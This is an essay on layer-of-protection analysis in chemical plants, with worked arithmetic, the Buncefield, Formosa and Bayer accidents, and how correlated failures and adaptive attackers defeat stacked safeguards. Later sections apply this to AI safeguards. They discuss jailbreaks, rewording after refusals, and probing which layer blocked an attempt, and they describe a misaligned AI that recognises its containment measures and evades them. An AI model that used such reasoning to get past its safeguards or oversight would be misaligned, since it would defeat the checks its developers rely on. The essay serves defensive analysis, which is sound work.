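# Safety barriers and layers of protection when the hazard is an adversary

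## How do chemical plants use layers of protection?

A layer of protection is a device, system or human action that can stop an accident sequence by itself. Chemical plants, refineries and fuel depots hold large amounts of material that can burn, explode or poison people, so engineers place several layers in a row rather than trust any single one. They use multiplication to estimate how often all the layers will fail together. The estimate is right only under certain conditions, and engineers seldom state one of them, that the hazard must not choose when and how it tests the safeguards. This holds for a pressure surge but not for a person trying to defeat the safeguards, and developers of AI systems now stack safeguards against such people. How much of the plant engineers' method carries over to these opponents depends on what the method assumes.

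### The layers around a vessel

A chemical plant might react two liquids in a closed vessel and use cooling water to carry away the heat they give off. If the cooling stops, temperature and pressure rise until the vessel bursts.

During normal operation, a control system reads the temperature and pressure and adjusts valves to hold them steady. If the pressure rises anyway, an alarm sounds and an operator has some minutes to shut off the feed. If that doesn't work, a safety instrumented system automatically brings the plant to a safe state, using sensors, logic and valves separate from normal control. If that fails too, a spring-loaded relief valve opens at a set pressure and vents the contents. If liquid escapes, a dike (a low wall around the equipment) keeps it from spreading, and emergency crews on the site and in the town limit the harm. *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), from the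 American Institute of Chemical Engineers' Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), gives much the same series and turned the practice of a few companies into a common method.

The best-known picture of such a series comes from the psychologist James Reason, who drew the defences as slices of Swiss cheese standing one behind another. Every slice has holes, and a hazard gets through only when the holes line up. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide (or Bias) the Understanding and Analysis of Risks* divides the holes into active failures, meaning errors and violations by front-line workers, and latent failures, such as a poor management decision or a flawed design. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* says that the holes "open and close at random" and that the model directs attention to randomness as opposed to deliberate action.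 The picture spread widely, and the same article quotes a safety expert who sat through six conference speakers in a row showing it.

### The arithmetic

Plant staff had long argued about how many layers of protection were enough, and CCPS recalls that the loudest or most persistent person sometimes settled the matter. Staff wanted a number, which the Swiss cheese model doesn't provide. During the 1990s several companies developed layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the failure probabilities of the independent layers that protect against it. Two of its originators and a colleague think engineers have probably done several million of these analyses since (Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*).

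In the steps CCPS lists, the analyst first picks a consequence serious enough to matter and one scenario that leads to it. The analyst then identifies the initiating event, which is the smallest combination of failures or errors that can start the sequence, and estimates how many times a year it happens. Next, the analyst identifies the independent layers and gives each a probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the chance that the layer does not work when it has to act. Multiplying the initiating event's frequency by all the PFDs gives a yearly accident frequency, which the analyst compares with the company's target. If the frequency is too high, the plant needs another layer or a better one.

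Analysts often estimate the initiating frequency by counting how many times a year an error could occur and multiplying by the chance of error each time. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) uses the example of a depot that fills a petrol tank from ships 50 times a year. If staff open the valves to the wrong tank once in 200 fills, that error starts a possible overflow 50 × 0.005 = 0.25 times a year, or once every four years. Other errors can cause the same overflow, and Chambers, who works for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, argues that analysts should add their contributions together. Analysts who consider only the worst error tend to ask for too little protection.

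For the vessel with the failing cooling, suppose these values:

| Event | Frequency or probability | Accidents a year if no later layer works |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling fails (initiating event) | 0.1 a year | 0.1 |
| Alarm and operator fail to stop the sequence | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Safety instrumented system fails | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

The result is one accident in a million years, though no single part is nearly that reliable. The operator misses one alarm in ten, and the two pieces of hardware each fail once in a hundred demands. The method is attractive because multiplying the failure probabilities of ordinary components gives a very low accident rate.

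Now suppose that the alarm and the safety instrumented system take their pressure reading from the same sensor, and that this sensor fails with probability 0.005. When it fails, the alarm stays silent and the safety system does nothing. When it works, the remaining parts of the two layers fail independently with the probabilities in the table. The chance that both layers fail is then

0.005 + (0.995 × 0.1 × 0.01) = 0.005995,

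against 0.001 when they share nothing. Multiplied by the initiating frequency and the relief valve's PFD, that makes about six accidents in a million years instead of one. (An analyst who counts the sensor's 0.005 inside the two PFDs, and not on top of them, gets a factor of about 5.5.)

The sensor alone accounts for five-sixths of the new joint probability. If training made the operator ten times more reliable, the chance that both layers fail would drop only from 0.0060 to 0.0051. No improvement to the other parts of these two layers can reduce it below 0.005.

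Engineers call the sensor a common cause: a single fault, condition or weakness that defeats several layers at once. Independence is the condition that one layer's failure makes another layer's failure no more likely. Here that condition fails badly. Taken alone, the safety system with its sensor fails about 1.5 times in a hundred demands, but on those occasions when the alarm layer has already failed, it fails nearly 6 times in a hundred. (Statisticians express the link between the two failures as a covariance.)

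### What counts as a layer

A plant has many things that might help in an emergency, and LOPA gives credit to few of them. CCPS defines an independent protection layer as a device, system or action that can prevent the undesired consequence regardless of the initiating event and of what any other layer does. It requires seven attributes, most of which the consultancy Primatech explains in Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*:

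- independence from the initiating event and from every other layer that the analyst credits;
- functionality, meaning that the layer can stop the sequence in time and in every operating mode where the hazard can arise;
- integrity, meaning that it delivers the risk reduction claimed for it, which is to say its PFD;
- reliability, the probability that it works to specification over a stated period;
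- auditability, so that staff can test and inspect it at intervals;
- access security, the physical means and administrative rules that make unintended or unauthorised changes less likely;
- management of change, a formal review of every modification before anyone makes it.

Primatech's access security criterion includes protection against physical and cyber attack. Engineers therefore consider attackers, but only when deciding whether a layer qualifies. Once it does, none of the factors they multiply accounts for someone who might attack it.

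Analysts disagree somewhat about what to do when layers are not fully independent. Primatech's rule is to credit only one of the layers that a common cause affects, and to choose the one with the highest PFD if in doubt. For the vessel with the shared sensor, that means crediting the alarm and ignoring the safety system, which gives one accident in 10,000 years. The true figure under the stated assumptions is about one in 167,000 years, so the rule overstates the risk about seventeenfold, while plain multiplication understates it sixfold. Jin and Summers point out in *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* (2016) that assuming independence may be too optimistic, while ignoring a partly dependent layer is pessimistic. For a gas pipeline, they work out the combined risk with event trees and fault trees, which are diagrams that trace how each component's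 failure contributes to the accident. Bridges and colleagues are stricter, saying that LOPA cannot be used if the layers are dependent and that the analyst has to use those diagrams instead.

It also matters what counts as part of a layer. Relief valves often have hand-operated block valves before or after them, and a relief valve behind a closed block valve protects nothing. While CCPS was preparing a later guidebook, several companies shared studies of their own plants. The relief valves had PFDs between 0.001 and 0.02. The chance that someone had left a block valve closed by mistake was about 0.01 to 0.04, even though the valve carried a tag marking it as sealed open. Human error could therefore contribute more to the risk than the mechanical failures recorded in reliability tables. In the worked example, including this error raises the relief valve's PFD from 0.01 to between 0.02 and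 0.05, and the accident frequency rises by the same factor. The guidebook's committee told plants to assume a PFD of 0.1 for a relief valve with block valves until they met one of two conditions. They could prove by independent audit that staff leave block valves closed less than 0.5 per cent of the time, or they could install a stronger safeguard than a tag, such as a system of keys that forces people to open the valves in the right order.

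Bridges and colleagues are similarly wary of counting people as protection. An analyst may not count the same work group twice in one scenario, so a second operator on the same shift does not lower the calculated risk by another factor of ten. They also doubt the final figures, because each input could be about ten times too high or too low and the errors do not cancel. The same managers and maintenance crews look after every component, so if one layer is in worse condition than the tables suggest, the others probably are too. They call any calculated risk below one in 10,000 a year "meaningless", and the result in the worked example is a hundred times lower than that.

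Their evidence is a comparison with nuclear power. They write that licensing studies put the risk of a core meltdown at one in a million per reactor per year. They count eight meltdowns, three of them never published, in about 9,000 reactor-years of operation, which makes the real rate about a thousand times higher. The comparison is crude because it combines reactors of very different design and age. Nobody can check the three unpublished cases, but leaving them out still gives a rate more than 500 times the calculated one. Bridges and colleagues conclude that plants should trust LOPA to rank one safeguard against another but not believe the numbers themselves. That seems right for the vessel above, where the sixfold penalty for sharing a sensor is far more informative than the figure of a million years.

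### What regulators found after Buncefield

Early on Sunday 11 December 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England overflowed. The vapour exploded, and the fire spread to 20 large tanks and burned for five days. The accident caused 43 minor injuries and about £1 billion in losses. No one died, but many people might have if it had happened on a working day.

The official response centred on independence. Depots like Buncefield were to fit an automatic system against overfilling that was "physically and electrically separate" from the gauge used to fill the tank, according to a draft note by the British pipeline operators' association (UKOPA (2008)). A task group of industry and regulators proposed LOPA as the common way to decide how reliable the new system had to be. Regulators therefore received many analyses of nearly the same accident from different companies, which gave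 them a rare chance to see how people apply the method on their own.

*A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) found that companies had applied the method poorly. It examined in detail seven of 15 studies supplied by the Health and Safety Executive. Many did not show that their layers were independent. The same level sensor or logic controller often appeared in more than one layer, and operators who were busy running the transfer were also supposed to answer the emergency alarm. One company counted the failure of its tank gauge as an initiating event and then took credit for the alarm that depended on that gauge.

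Another company had split its initiating event into small steps and multiplied their probabilities. For a ship that arrives with too much ethanol, it multiplied 14 deliveries a year by a 0.001 chance that the ship carried more than its papers stated, a 0.001 chance that an outside inspector missed this, and a 0.1 chance that the tank operator missed it too. The result was about 1.4 in a million a year. This is close to the final result of the worked example, which included three protection layers, but the company had not yet counted any. The reviewers judged such frequencies too low, suspected that the steps depended on one another, and noted that the operator might be counted again later as a protection layer.

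The industry got detailed guidance in 2009, and regulators then asked for new studies from the 50 British sites with tanks of this kind. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) reports that familiar mistakes recurred in these studies. In one, a first operator read the tank gauge and a second confirmed the reading by dipping the tank. The study assigned each a one-in-a-thousand chance of error and multiplied the two to get one in a million. But people who work together at one site influence each other, and the official guidance warned that a second check may add little or nothing. Regulators' specialists in human error also regarded one in a thousand as very low even for one operator. Other studies again counted an alarm as protection when the scenario had started with the failure of the alarm's own gauge, or relied on a single valve for two supposedly separate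 layers.

The first reviewers worked from documents alone and warned that they may have misread some of them. The errors they found did not always lead to bad decisions, since a few companies had also chosen values that were too cautious, and 11 of the 15 early studies still recommended better overfill protection. But the independence errors lowered the calculated risk. Chambers and Pearson consider layers sufficiently independent when no failure in one can cause a failure in another. Companies that knew the regulator would read their work still could not reliably show this.

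### Demands that come from physics and error

All of these errors concern the safeguards. The other half of the calculation is the demands on those safeguards, and the reviewers asked only how often these occur. A pump trips, a ship carries too much fuel, or an operator opens the wrong valve. Each happens at some rate, which is the same whether the relief valve works or is stuck shut. A crew that overfills a tank did not choose that tank because its gauge was broken. LOPA rests on the unstated premise that demands arise from physics and ordinary error, and do not depend on the safeguards.

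Physical causes can still make harmful events coincide. Bridges and colleagues describe a water pipe in Houston that electric heating keeps from freezing. If the power fails once a year and the city has one week of frost a year, the pipe seems to freeze about 0.02 times a year. But frost causes some of the power failures, and the analyst should not multiply those by 0.02. An engineer who knows about this link can correct for it, because the weather will not change in response.

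Hazards like this are stochastic, meaning that their demands do not depend on what the safeguards are. They may be frequent or rare, and they may strike several layers at once. The source of a strategic hazard observes or learns about the safeguards and changes its behaviour to get past them. The shared sensor's failure probability of 0.005 is the chance that the sensor will be dead when a reaction runs away. It is of very little use for predicting the success of a saboteur who can find out when the sensor is dead, or can break it. Even in plants without saboteurs, workers sometimes bypass a safety device on purpose to keep production going.

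AI developers face a version of the same problem. An AI model that can answer questions about chemistry or write software may also be able to help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. An AI safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving such help. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, run filters on what users type and what the model produces, and monitor accounts for signs of misuse. On a diagram, these safeguards look much like the layers around a vessel, but the demands on them include attacks by people who want the dangerous answer. An attacker may look for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block, and can reword the request after each refusal. A universal jailbreak works across many requests, so an attacker who finds one does not have to start over for each question.

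With misuse, the opponent is a person outside the system. A misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, would also be a strategic hazard if it could recognise the measures meant to contain it and change its behaviour to get around them. If it could not do this, or never did, it would be closer to a faulty pump.

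## What happens to the arithmetic when someone chooses the demand?

A layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is an average over the demands the plant produces. A safety system may catch nearly every slow rise in pressure but miss some of the fast ones, so its PFD depends on the proportion of each. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, call this mix the demand profile. They stress that a reliability figure describes a product in one particular environment, and that engineers cannot use tests under one mix of demands to predict how it will perform under another. An attacker can deliberately change a plant's mix, which otherwise seldom changes much.

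### Two layers and three types of attack

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, worked out how the mix of attacks affects two security layers in a row. Their example is a pair of intrusion detection systems, programs that watch a network for hostile activity. For each kind of attack, the first system has a chance a of missing it and the second has a chance b. They assume that the two systems miss any specific attack independently, so the chance that both miss it is a × b. Nobody knows which attack will come next, so the overall chance that both systems miss is the mean of a × b, weighted by how often each attack occurs.

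The mean of a product is not usually the product of the means. The gap between them is the covariance, which is defined as the mean of

[a − mean(a)] × [b − mean(b)].

Multiplying out the brackets and taking the mean leaves mean(a × b) − mean(a) × mean(b). Therefore

chance that both miss = mean(a) × mean(b) + covariance(a, b).

LOPA calculates only the first term. The covariance is positive when the two layers tend to miss the same attacks, and negative when each layer is strong where the other is weak. Unlike the layers with the shared pressure sensor, these two can fail together without sharing a part, because the same attacks are hard for both to stop.

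Suppose that attacks come in three types, and that each layer's miss rate is constant within a type:

| Attack type | Share of attacks | A misses | B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Less common | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Weighted average | | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.0091 |

An analyst who knows only the two averages multiplies 0.027 by 0.035 and expects about 9 attacks in 10,000 to get through. The true figure when attacks are random is about 91 in 10,000, and the covariance accounts for nine-tenths of it. Only one attack in a hundred is of the rare type, but such attacks cause almost four-fifths of the joint failures.

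An attacker who knows the table will use only the rare type and get through 72 per cent of the time. That is about 80 times the rate for random attacks and 760 times the rate the analyst expected.

The formula still holds when the attacker uses only the rare type. That type's share becomes 1, the average miss rates become 0.9 and 0.8, and the covariance falls to zero because every attack is now of the same type. The two layers fail independently, as LOPA requires, but they still let through 72% of attacks. Proving independence would therefore not have prevented the analyst's error. The PFDs were wrong because they were based on a mix of attacks that the attacker had no reason to keep.

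The 72 per cent assumes that the attacker knows or can discover which type works, and can carry it out. The figure would be too low if some variants of the rare attack beat both layers every time and the attacker could tell them apart, because the attacker would then use those variants. Littlewood and Strigini deal with such variation by adding a separate covariance term within each type, and suggest defining types more narrowly to shrink that term. They remark that the attack population is "under the control of attackers", but their model still treats the next attack as a random draw. There is a dispute about whether anyone can estimate the probabilities for that draw, but the 72 per cent does not depend on it.

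### Do real layers fail together?

This would matter little if layers rarely shared weaknesses. The best-known test of whether they do comes from software reliability, where there was no attacker. Engineers had proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. In theory, the method is very reliable if the versions fail independently.

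Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before the experimenters ran it on a million more.

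Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 tests, according to a calculation in The Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives different answers at limited precision. Others considered only one of the two cases in which an angle shows that three points lie on a line. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and that people working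 alone then make the same mistakes there.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one application, with programs of about a thousand lines at most, and that most of the programmers had less than a year's work experience. They concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at the very low failure rates such software requires.

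Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The agents produced 48 working versions in three programming languages. At least two versions failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Many versions contained the same geometrical mistake. They calculated the circle that passes through three points, but the task called for the smallest circle that contains them, which is sometimes a different circle.

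Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on 387 tests on average, and a majority vote among three failed on 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 tests, while the worst trio failed on 419, which is also the number of tests that at least two programs failed together within each of the three languages. Voting seems to have removed the mistakes peculiar to single programs and left the ones that many programs share. For random inputs, 419 failures in a million is a low rate. But a program that fails on an input will normally fail on it every time, so someone who could choose the input would defeat the worst trio at every attempt.

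Some evidence suggests that shared failures are more common on unusual inputs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 language models write programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs gave 44 per cent of the improvement expected from independent failures, and 24 per cent when the same model wrote all five. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size. Part of that difference may only reflect the larger number of edge-case tests, because the study's measure rises with the number of tests even if the overlap stays the same. If the rest is real, it puts defenders at a disadvantage, because inputs at the limits of what a program accepts are an obvious thing for an attacker to try.

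Tests of security products give more direct evidence. The testing company NSS Labs ran known exploits (code or data that takes advantage of a software flaw) against 37 products, including firewalls, intrusion prevention systems and antivirus programs. In *Correlation of Detection Failures*, Frei (2013) compared what different products had missed. For 91 per cent of the 606 possible pairs, multiplying the two miss rates underestimated how often both products failed. The measured joint rate averaged between 1.3 and 5.8 times the estimate, depending on which groups of products he paired, and for one pair it was 87 times the estimate.

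In 2013 NSS Labs tested nine firewalls against 1,711 exploits, and on average each firewall missed 4 per cent of them. If nine such firewalls failed independently, an exploit would get past all of them about once in four trillion tries. In the test, eight exploits got past all nine, so an exploit chosen at random from the collection had about a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so. An attacker who knew which eight to use could have beaten any combination of those firewalls, as NSS Labs had set them up. Frei's explanation is that most vendors get their threat information from the same sources and so have the same gaps.

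Pairs of products still did much better than single ones. Network devices missed 5.8 per cent of exploits alone and 0.8 per cent in pairs. Antivirus programs improved less, from 45 to 26 per cent, though NSS Labs tested these with only 43 exploits. The choice of partner mattered a great deal, and across all the tests 19 well-matched pairs blocked every exploit used against them. In the 2012 tests, one exploit got past 11 of the 16 intrusion prevention systems, so a buyer picking blindly would have needed 12 to be sure of including one that caught it. eWEEK reported that blocking every exploit took at least 12 systems, which is true only for such a buyer.

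### Three ways to make layers differ

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three approaches to building layers that do not fail together.

Designers who use separation keep the layers away from common causes of failure by giving them different power supplies, putting them in different buildings, or forbidding their programmers to talk to each other. At best, this makes the layers' failures independent, and Littlewood and Strigini don't expect designers to achieve that. In mathematical models of software failure, any influence the layers still share makes them more likely to fail together, even if they share only their inputs. Knight and Leveson's experiment relied almost entirely on separation between the students.

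Forced diversity makes the layers different on purpose. Designers might require two teams to use different algorithms, so that what one team finds hard is less likely to be hard for the other. In theory this can push the covariance below zero, which separation cannot do. But designers still don't know which weaknesses each layer will have. Ron and colleagues varied the coding agent, the model and the programming language, and the same geometrical mistake appeared in all three languages and with several agents.

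In tailored diversity, designers find out what tends to get past the first layer and choose a second that is especially good at stopping it. Suppose a designer already has layer A from the table and can add either B or another layer, D. D misses 6 per cent of the common attacks, 5 per cent of the less common ones and 2 per cent of the rare ones. Its average miss rate is 5.9 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent for B, so a designer who ranks products by their averages will buy B. But A and D together miss about 12 random attacks in 10,000, while A and B together miss 91. An attacker who picks the best type of attack succeeds 1.8 per cent of the time against A and D, compared with 72 per cent against A and B. Littlewood and Strigini therefore ask testers to report results for each category of attack, as well as an average over some mixture.

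How much diversity a measure provides depends on the threat. Putting two servers in different cities protects against losing both to one fire, but does nothing against a software flaw. If the threat is a gang with only enough people for one physical break-in, distance may do more than make the two losses independent, because an attack on one server makes a simultaneous attack on the other less likely.

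### Retries and feedback

All the figures for attackers so far describe a single attempt. If each attempt has a 0.001 chance of getting past every layer, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63.

The same calculation applies to a relief valve with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.001. If the vessel's cooling fails once every ten years, a thousand demands on the valve would take 10,000 years, but an attacker with a simple script may be able to make a thousand demands in an afternoon.

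The 63 per cent assumes that the attacker loses nothing by failing, that the defender does not react to failed attempts, and that every attempt has the same, independent chance of success. Many filters give the same answer to the same input, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating an attack and has to vary it, for instance by rewording a request to an AI model. The 0.001 then means that one variant in a thousand works. It could also mean that one system in a thousand has a hole and the other 999 have none. In that case, further attempts on the same system are useless, and the chance of success is still 0.001 after a million of them. A tester who tries one attack on each of many systems cannot tell these two situations apart.

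Where variants do differ, an attacker who succeeds once can also keep reusing the variant that worked, with a chance of success now close to 1. Littlewood and Strigini therefore treat novel intrusions separately from later ones, in which intruders may exploit a known hole intensively until someone closes it.

Attackers do better still if they can learn from their failures. If two layers each independently let through one variant in a hundred, an attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked needs 10,000 attempts (100 × 100) on average to find a variant that beats both. An attacker who can see which layer stopped the attack can keep whatever beat the first layer while working on the second. That takes about 100 attempts per layer, or 200 in total. A third such layer raises the total to about 300, compared with a million for the attacker who sees only the overall result.

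Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, has a neat illustration of this. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, and a burglar who tries combinations blindly will need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the burglar can solve the dials one at a time, in about 500 attempts. (Simon's burglar never tries a setting twice, so each dial takes 50 attempts on average and not 100.)

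Attempts are a rough measure of attacker effort, which is the time, money, skill, access and equipment needed to defeat a safeguard. This effort adds up across layers instead of multiplying only if the attacker gets separate feedback from each layer and can keep partial successes. If a change that fools the second layer also spoils the disguise that fooled the first, the attacker has to start again, and the total number of attempts moves back towards 10,000. A defender wants the attacker to be in the position of Simon's watchmaker, whose half-built watches fall to pieces whenever the telephone rings. Simon estimates that this man takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch as a rival who builds it from small units that hold together.

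Dark Reading's *When Layers On Layers Of Security Equals LOL Security* describes a demonstration by Rahul Kashyap of the security company Bromium. He took a publicly known rootkit, a program that hides deep inside an operating system, and kept adjusting it until it got past seven layers of protection on one computer. The article doesn't report how many adjustments he needed. It also helped that all seven layers relied on the kernel, the core of the operating system, so defeating the kernel defeated them all.

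The outcome for the defender can therefore be worse than addition. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the 13 root name servers, which hold the top level of the internet's address directory, and imagine an attacker who wants to corrupt all of them unnoticed. If each server has its own well-chosen password, the attacker has to do the same work 13 times. If all 13 run software with the same back door, defeating them all takes hardly more work than defeating one. If corrupting a single server is enough to mislead the rest, the extra servers only give the attacker more places to start.

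### When does another layer still help?

Almost any extra layer reduces the number of random attacks that get through, but a layer helps against an attacker who chooses how to attack only if it makes that attacker's best option worse.

Against layers A and B, the attacker's best option is the rare attack, which succeeds 72 per cent of the time. Suppose the defender adds a third layer that stops 99 per cent of the common and less common attacks but none of the rare ones. In a test with the usual mix, it stops 98 per cent of attacks, but the attacker's chance of success remains 72 per cent. A third layer that stops every rare attack and nothing else would stop only 1 per cent of attacks in the same test, and a buyer would probably reject it. Yet it would cut the attacker's chance from 72 to 2 per cent, because the best remaining option would be the less common type, which gets past both A and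 B 2 per cent of the time.

A 2 per cent chance of success per attempt is still not much protection if the attacker can keep trying, since they will need about 50 attempts on average. If the defender locks an attacker out after five failures, and the attacker cannot come back under another name, the chance of getting in falls to about 10 per cent. The lockout would have been nearly useless without the third layer, because an attacker with a 72 per cent chance per attempt would get in within five attempts 99.8 per cent of the time. Both calculations assume that the five attempts are independent.

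A defender can also make it harder to defeat the layers one at a time. The system can return the same refusal whichever layer stopped the attack, so that the attacker can't tell which one it was. It can also change a layer often enough that a method that once got past it no longer works. Neither measure lowers any layer's miss rate in an ordinary test, but each can move the number of attempts the attacker needs from the sum across the layers towards the product. This works only to the extent that the layers have different weaknesses, because an attacker with one trick that beats them all doesn't need to know which layer stopped an earlier attempt.

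Finally, a new layer can damage the ones already there. The NSS Labs figures cannot show this, because Frei calculated each pair's performance from what each product missed on its own. Sullivan and Locasto, in *Defining a Model for Defense-In-Depth*, ran two ordinary antivirus programs on the same computer and gave them a standard set of harmless test files. In about a quarter of the tests, the pairing itself caused protection to fail.

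## Do plants already face hazards that adapt?

A plant's own staff can defeat its layers of protection without meaning any harm. An interlock is a device that blocks an action while conditions are unsafe. It may hold a valve shut while a vessel is under pressure, or stop a machine when someone opens its guard. Operators bypass interlocks that get in the way of the job. An interlock may trip when nothing is wrong, require conditions that the plant can't reach during start-up, or make operators wait for a supervisor when production is already late.

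Operators who adapt to a safeguard in this way are a strategic hazard, even though they want to finish the job rather than cause an accident.

### How work drifts toward danger

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as movement within a space bounded by the company's economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. Instructions never settle every detail of a job, so people keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for ways to save effort, and both pressures move the work toward the safety boundary. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while the company keeps them up.

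Layers of protection make this drift hard to see. Rasmussen points out that when someone violates one of several defences, there is "no immediate, visible effect". In the earlier example of a vessel that needs cooling, the safety instrumented system has to act only about once a century. A crew that disables it will probably see no consequences during their careers, and may reasonably conclude that it was never needed.

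The danger of one person's shortcut also depends on shortcuts others have taken elsewhere. Rasmussen traces the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge to decisions about ship design, cargo, passenger numbers and schedules. People in different departments made these decisions, each trying to save money or time, and none could easily see how the decisions combined. A shared pressure to cut costs can weaken many layers of protection at once.

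Rasmussen's main evidence is court reports on Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl. All four were disasters, so they can't show how often the same pressures exist for decades without causing one. He doesn't measure the pressures either. He explains how layers can decay together but doesn't predict when they will. Two American investigations show the process in more detail.

### Formosa Plastics, 2004

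On 23 April 2004, an explosion at the Formosa Plastics plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, killed five workers and severely injured three. The plant made PVC in batches from vinyl chloride, a highly flammable gas. After each batch, an operator washed out the reactor from above, then went downstairs and opened the reactor's bottom valve to drain the water.

In *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reconstructs what probably happened next. The operator who was cleaning reactor D306 went by mistake to D310, which was in the same position in another group of four reactors. D310 was in the middle of a batch at about 70 pounds per square inch, and an interlock kept its bottom valve shut above 10. The operator likely believed he was at the right reactor and the valve was faulty. He disconnected the valve's air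 lines, attached an emergency air hose and forced the valve open. About 15,000 pounds of vinyl chloride escaped into the building and ignited within minutes. He died in the explosion, so the Board had to infer his reasoning from the positions of the valves and hoses.

The hose was meant for a different emergency, a reaction getting out of control. In that case, operators were supposed to open the bottom valve and connect the reactor to an empty one. This would lower the pressure before the relief device vented gas into the air, a release the company would have had to report. The interlock would have kept the valve from opening, so the previous owner, Borden Chemical, added a bypass with quick-connect fittings.

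The interlock itself worked perfectly, and the operator reached for the hose because it worked. Suppose that such an interlock fails mechanically once in 100 demands, and that an operator who finds the valve shut forces it open one time in ten. The PFD of the whole layer is then

0.01 + (0.99 × 0.1) = 0.109,

or about eleven times the figure for the hardware. Making the hardware ten times more reliable would lower this only to about 0.101.

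A rule that a supervisor had to authorise the bypass also failed, because the operator apparently asked nobody. In 1992 a hazard analysis had recommended having a supervisor present at every bypass and replacing the hose with a system that required a supervisor's key, but Borden did neither. In 1999 another team considered the accidental emptying of a working reactor, which had already happened at least once, and accepted the interlock, written procedures and training as sufficient protection.

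When Formosa bought the plant in 2002, it removed the group leaders, who had been the operators' nearest source of help, and left one shift supervisor in charge of the whole plant. Operators on the lower floor did not normally carry radios, so they had to climb the stairs to check a reactor's status. According to the Board, operators were more likely to act alone because of these conditions and because using the hose left no trace.

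About 60 days before the explosion, another operator used the hose without permission and emptied a working reactor into the wrong tank. The plant's investigators set a deadline of 1 April for redesigning the bypass. Staff met several times but could not agree on a design, and the explosion came 22 days after the deadline.

The last defences also failed. The water-spray system in that part of the building did not start, though the Board doubts it would have prevented the explosion. The supervisor and operators tried to stop the leak when they should have evacuated, and the plant had not practised for a large release in more than ten years.

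### Bayer CropScience, 2008

At Bayer CropScience's plant in Institute, West Virginia, some operators routinely bypassed an interlock during start-up. The plant made methomyl, an ingredient of the pesticide Larvin, and used a vessel called the residue treater to destroy leftover methomyl in waste solvent. Methomyl gives off heat as it breaks down. Operators were supposed to partly fill the vessel with clean solvent, circulate it and heat it to 135°C before adding any methomyl, so that each addition would break down quickly and methomyl could not build up. Interlocks kept the feed valve closed until the temperature, pressure and circulation were right.

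But the heater was too weak. Operators told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that it could reach only about 130°C. So some of them bypassed the temperature interlock, opened the feed valve a few degrees early, and relied on heat from the methomyl to raise the temperature the rest of the way. This had worked before and became a habit.

In August 2008 the staff restarted the unit after a long shutdown, with a new control system and a new residue treater. This time they skipped the clean solvent and the heating. Operators bypassed the temperature interlock, and the new system's programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed. Changing the safety interlocks required a password, but supervisors commonly left themselves logged in so that operators could bypass troublesome devices during start-up.

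Equipment faults elsewhere in the unit had raised the methomyl in the feed to as much as 40 per cent, from a normal maximum of about 22 per cent. Laboratory samples from an earlier stage showed that something was wrong, but the staff were busy with other problems and did not review the results. Nobody took the required samples from the residue treater. Some operators thought there would be little methomyl so early in the start-up, and the night shift had not told the day shift that the feed was running.

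The feed began at about 4 a.m. on 28 August. That evening the temperature in the vessel started to climb. The operator at the controls thought the heater was working, but its steam valve was closed, and the heat was coming from a runaway reaction. At about 10:25 p.m. a pressure alarm sounded, and he sent two colleagues to look for a blocked vent. The vessel exploded eight minutes later and killed them both.

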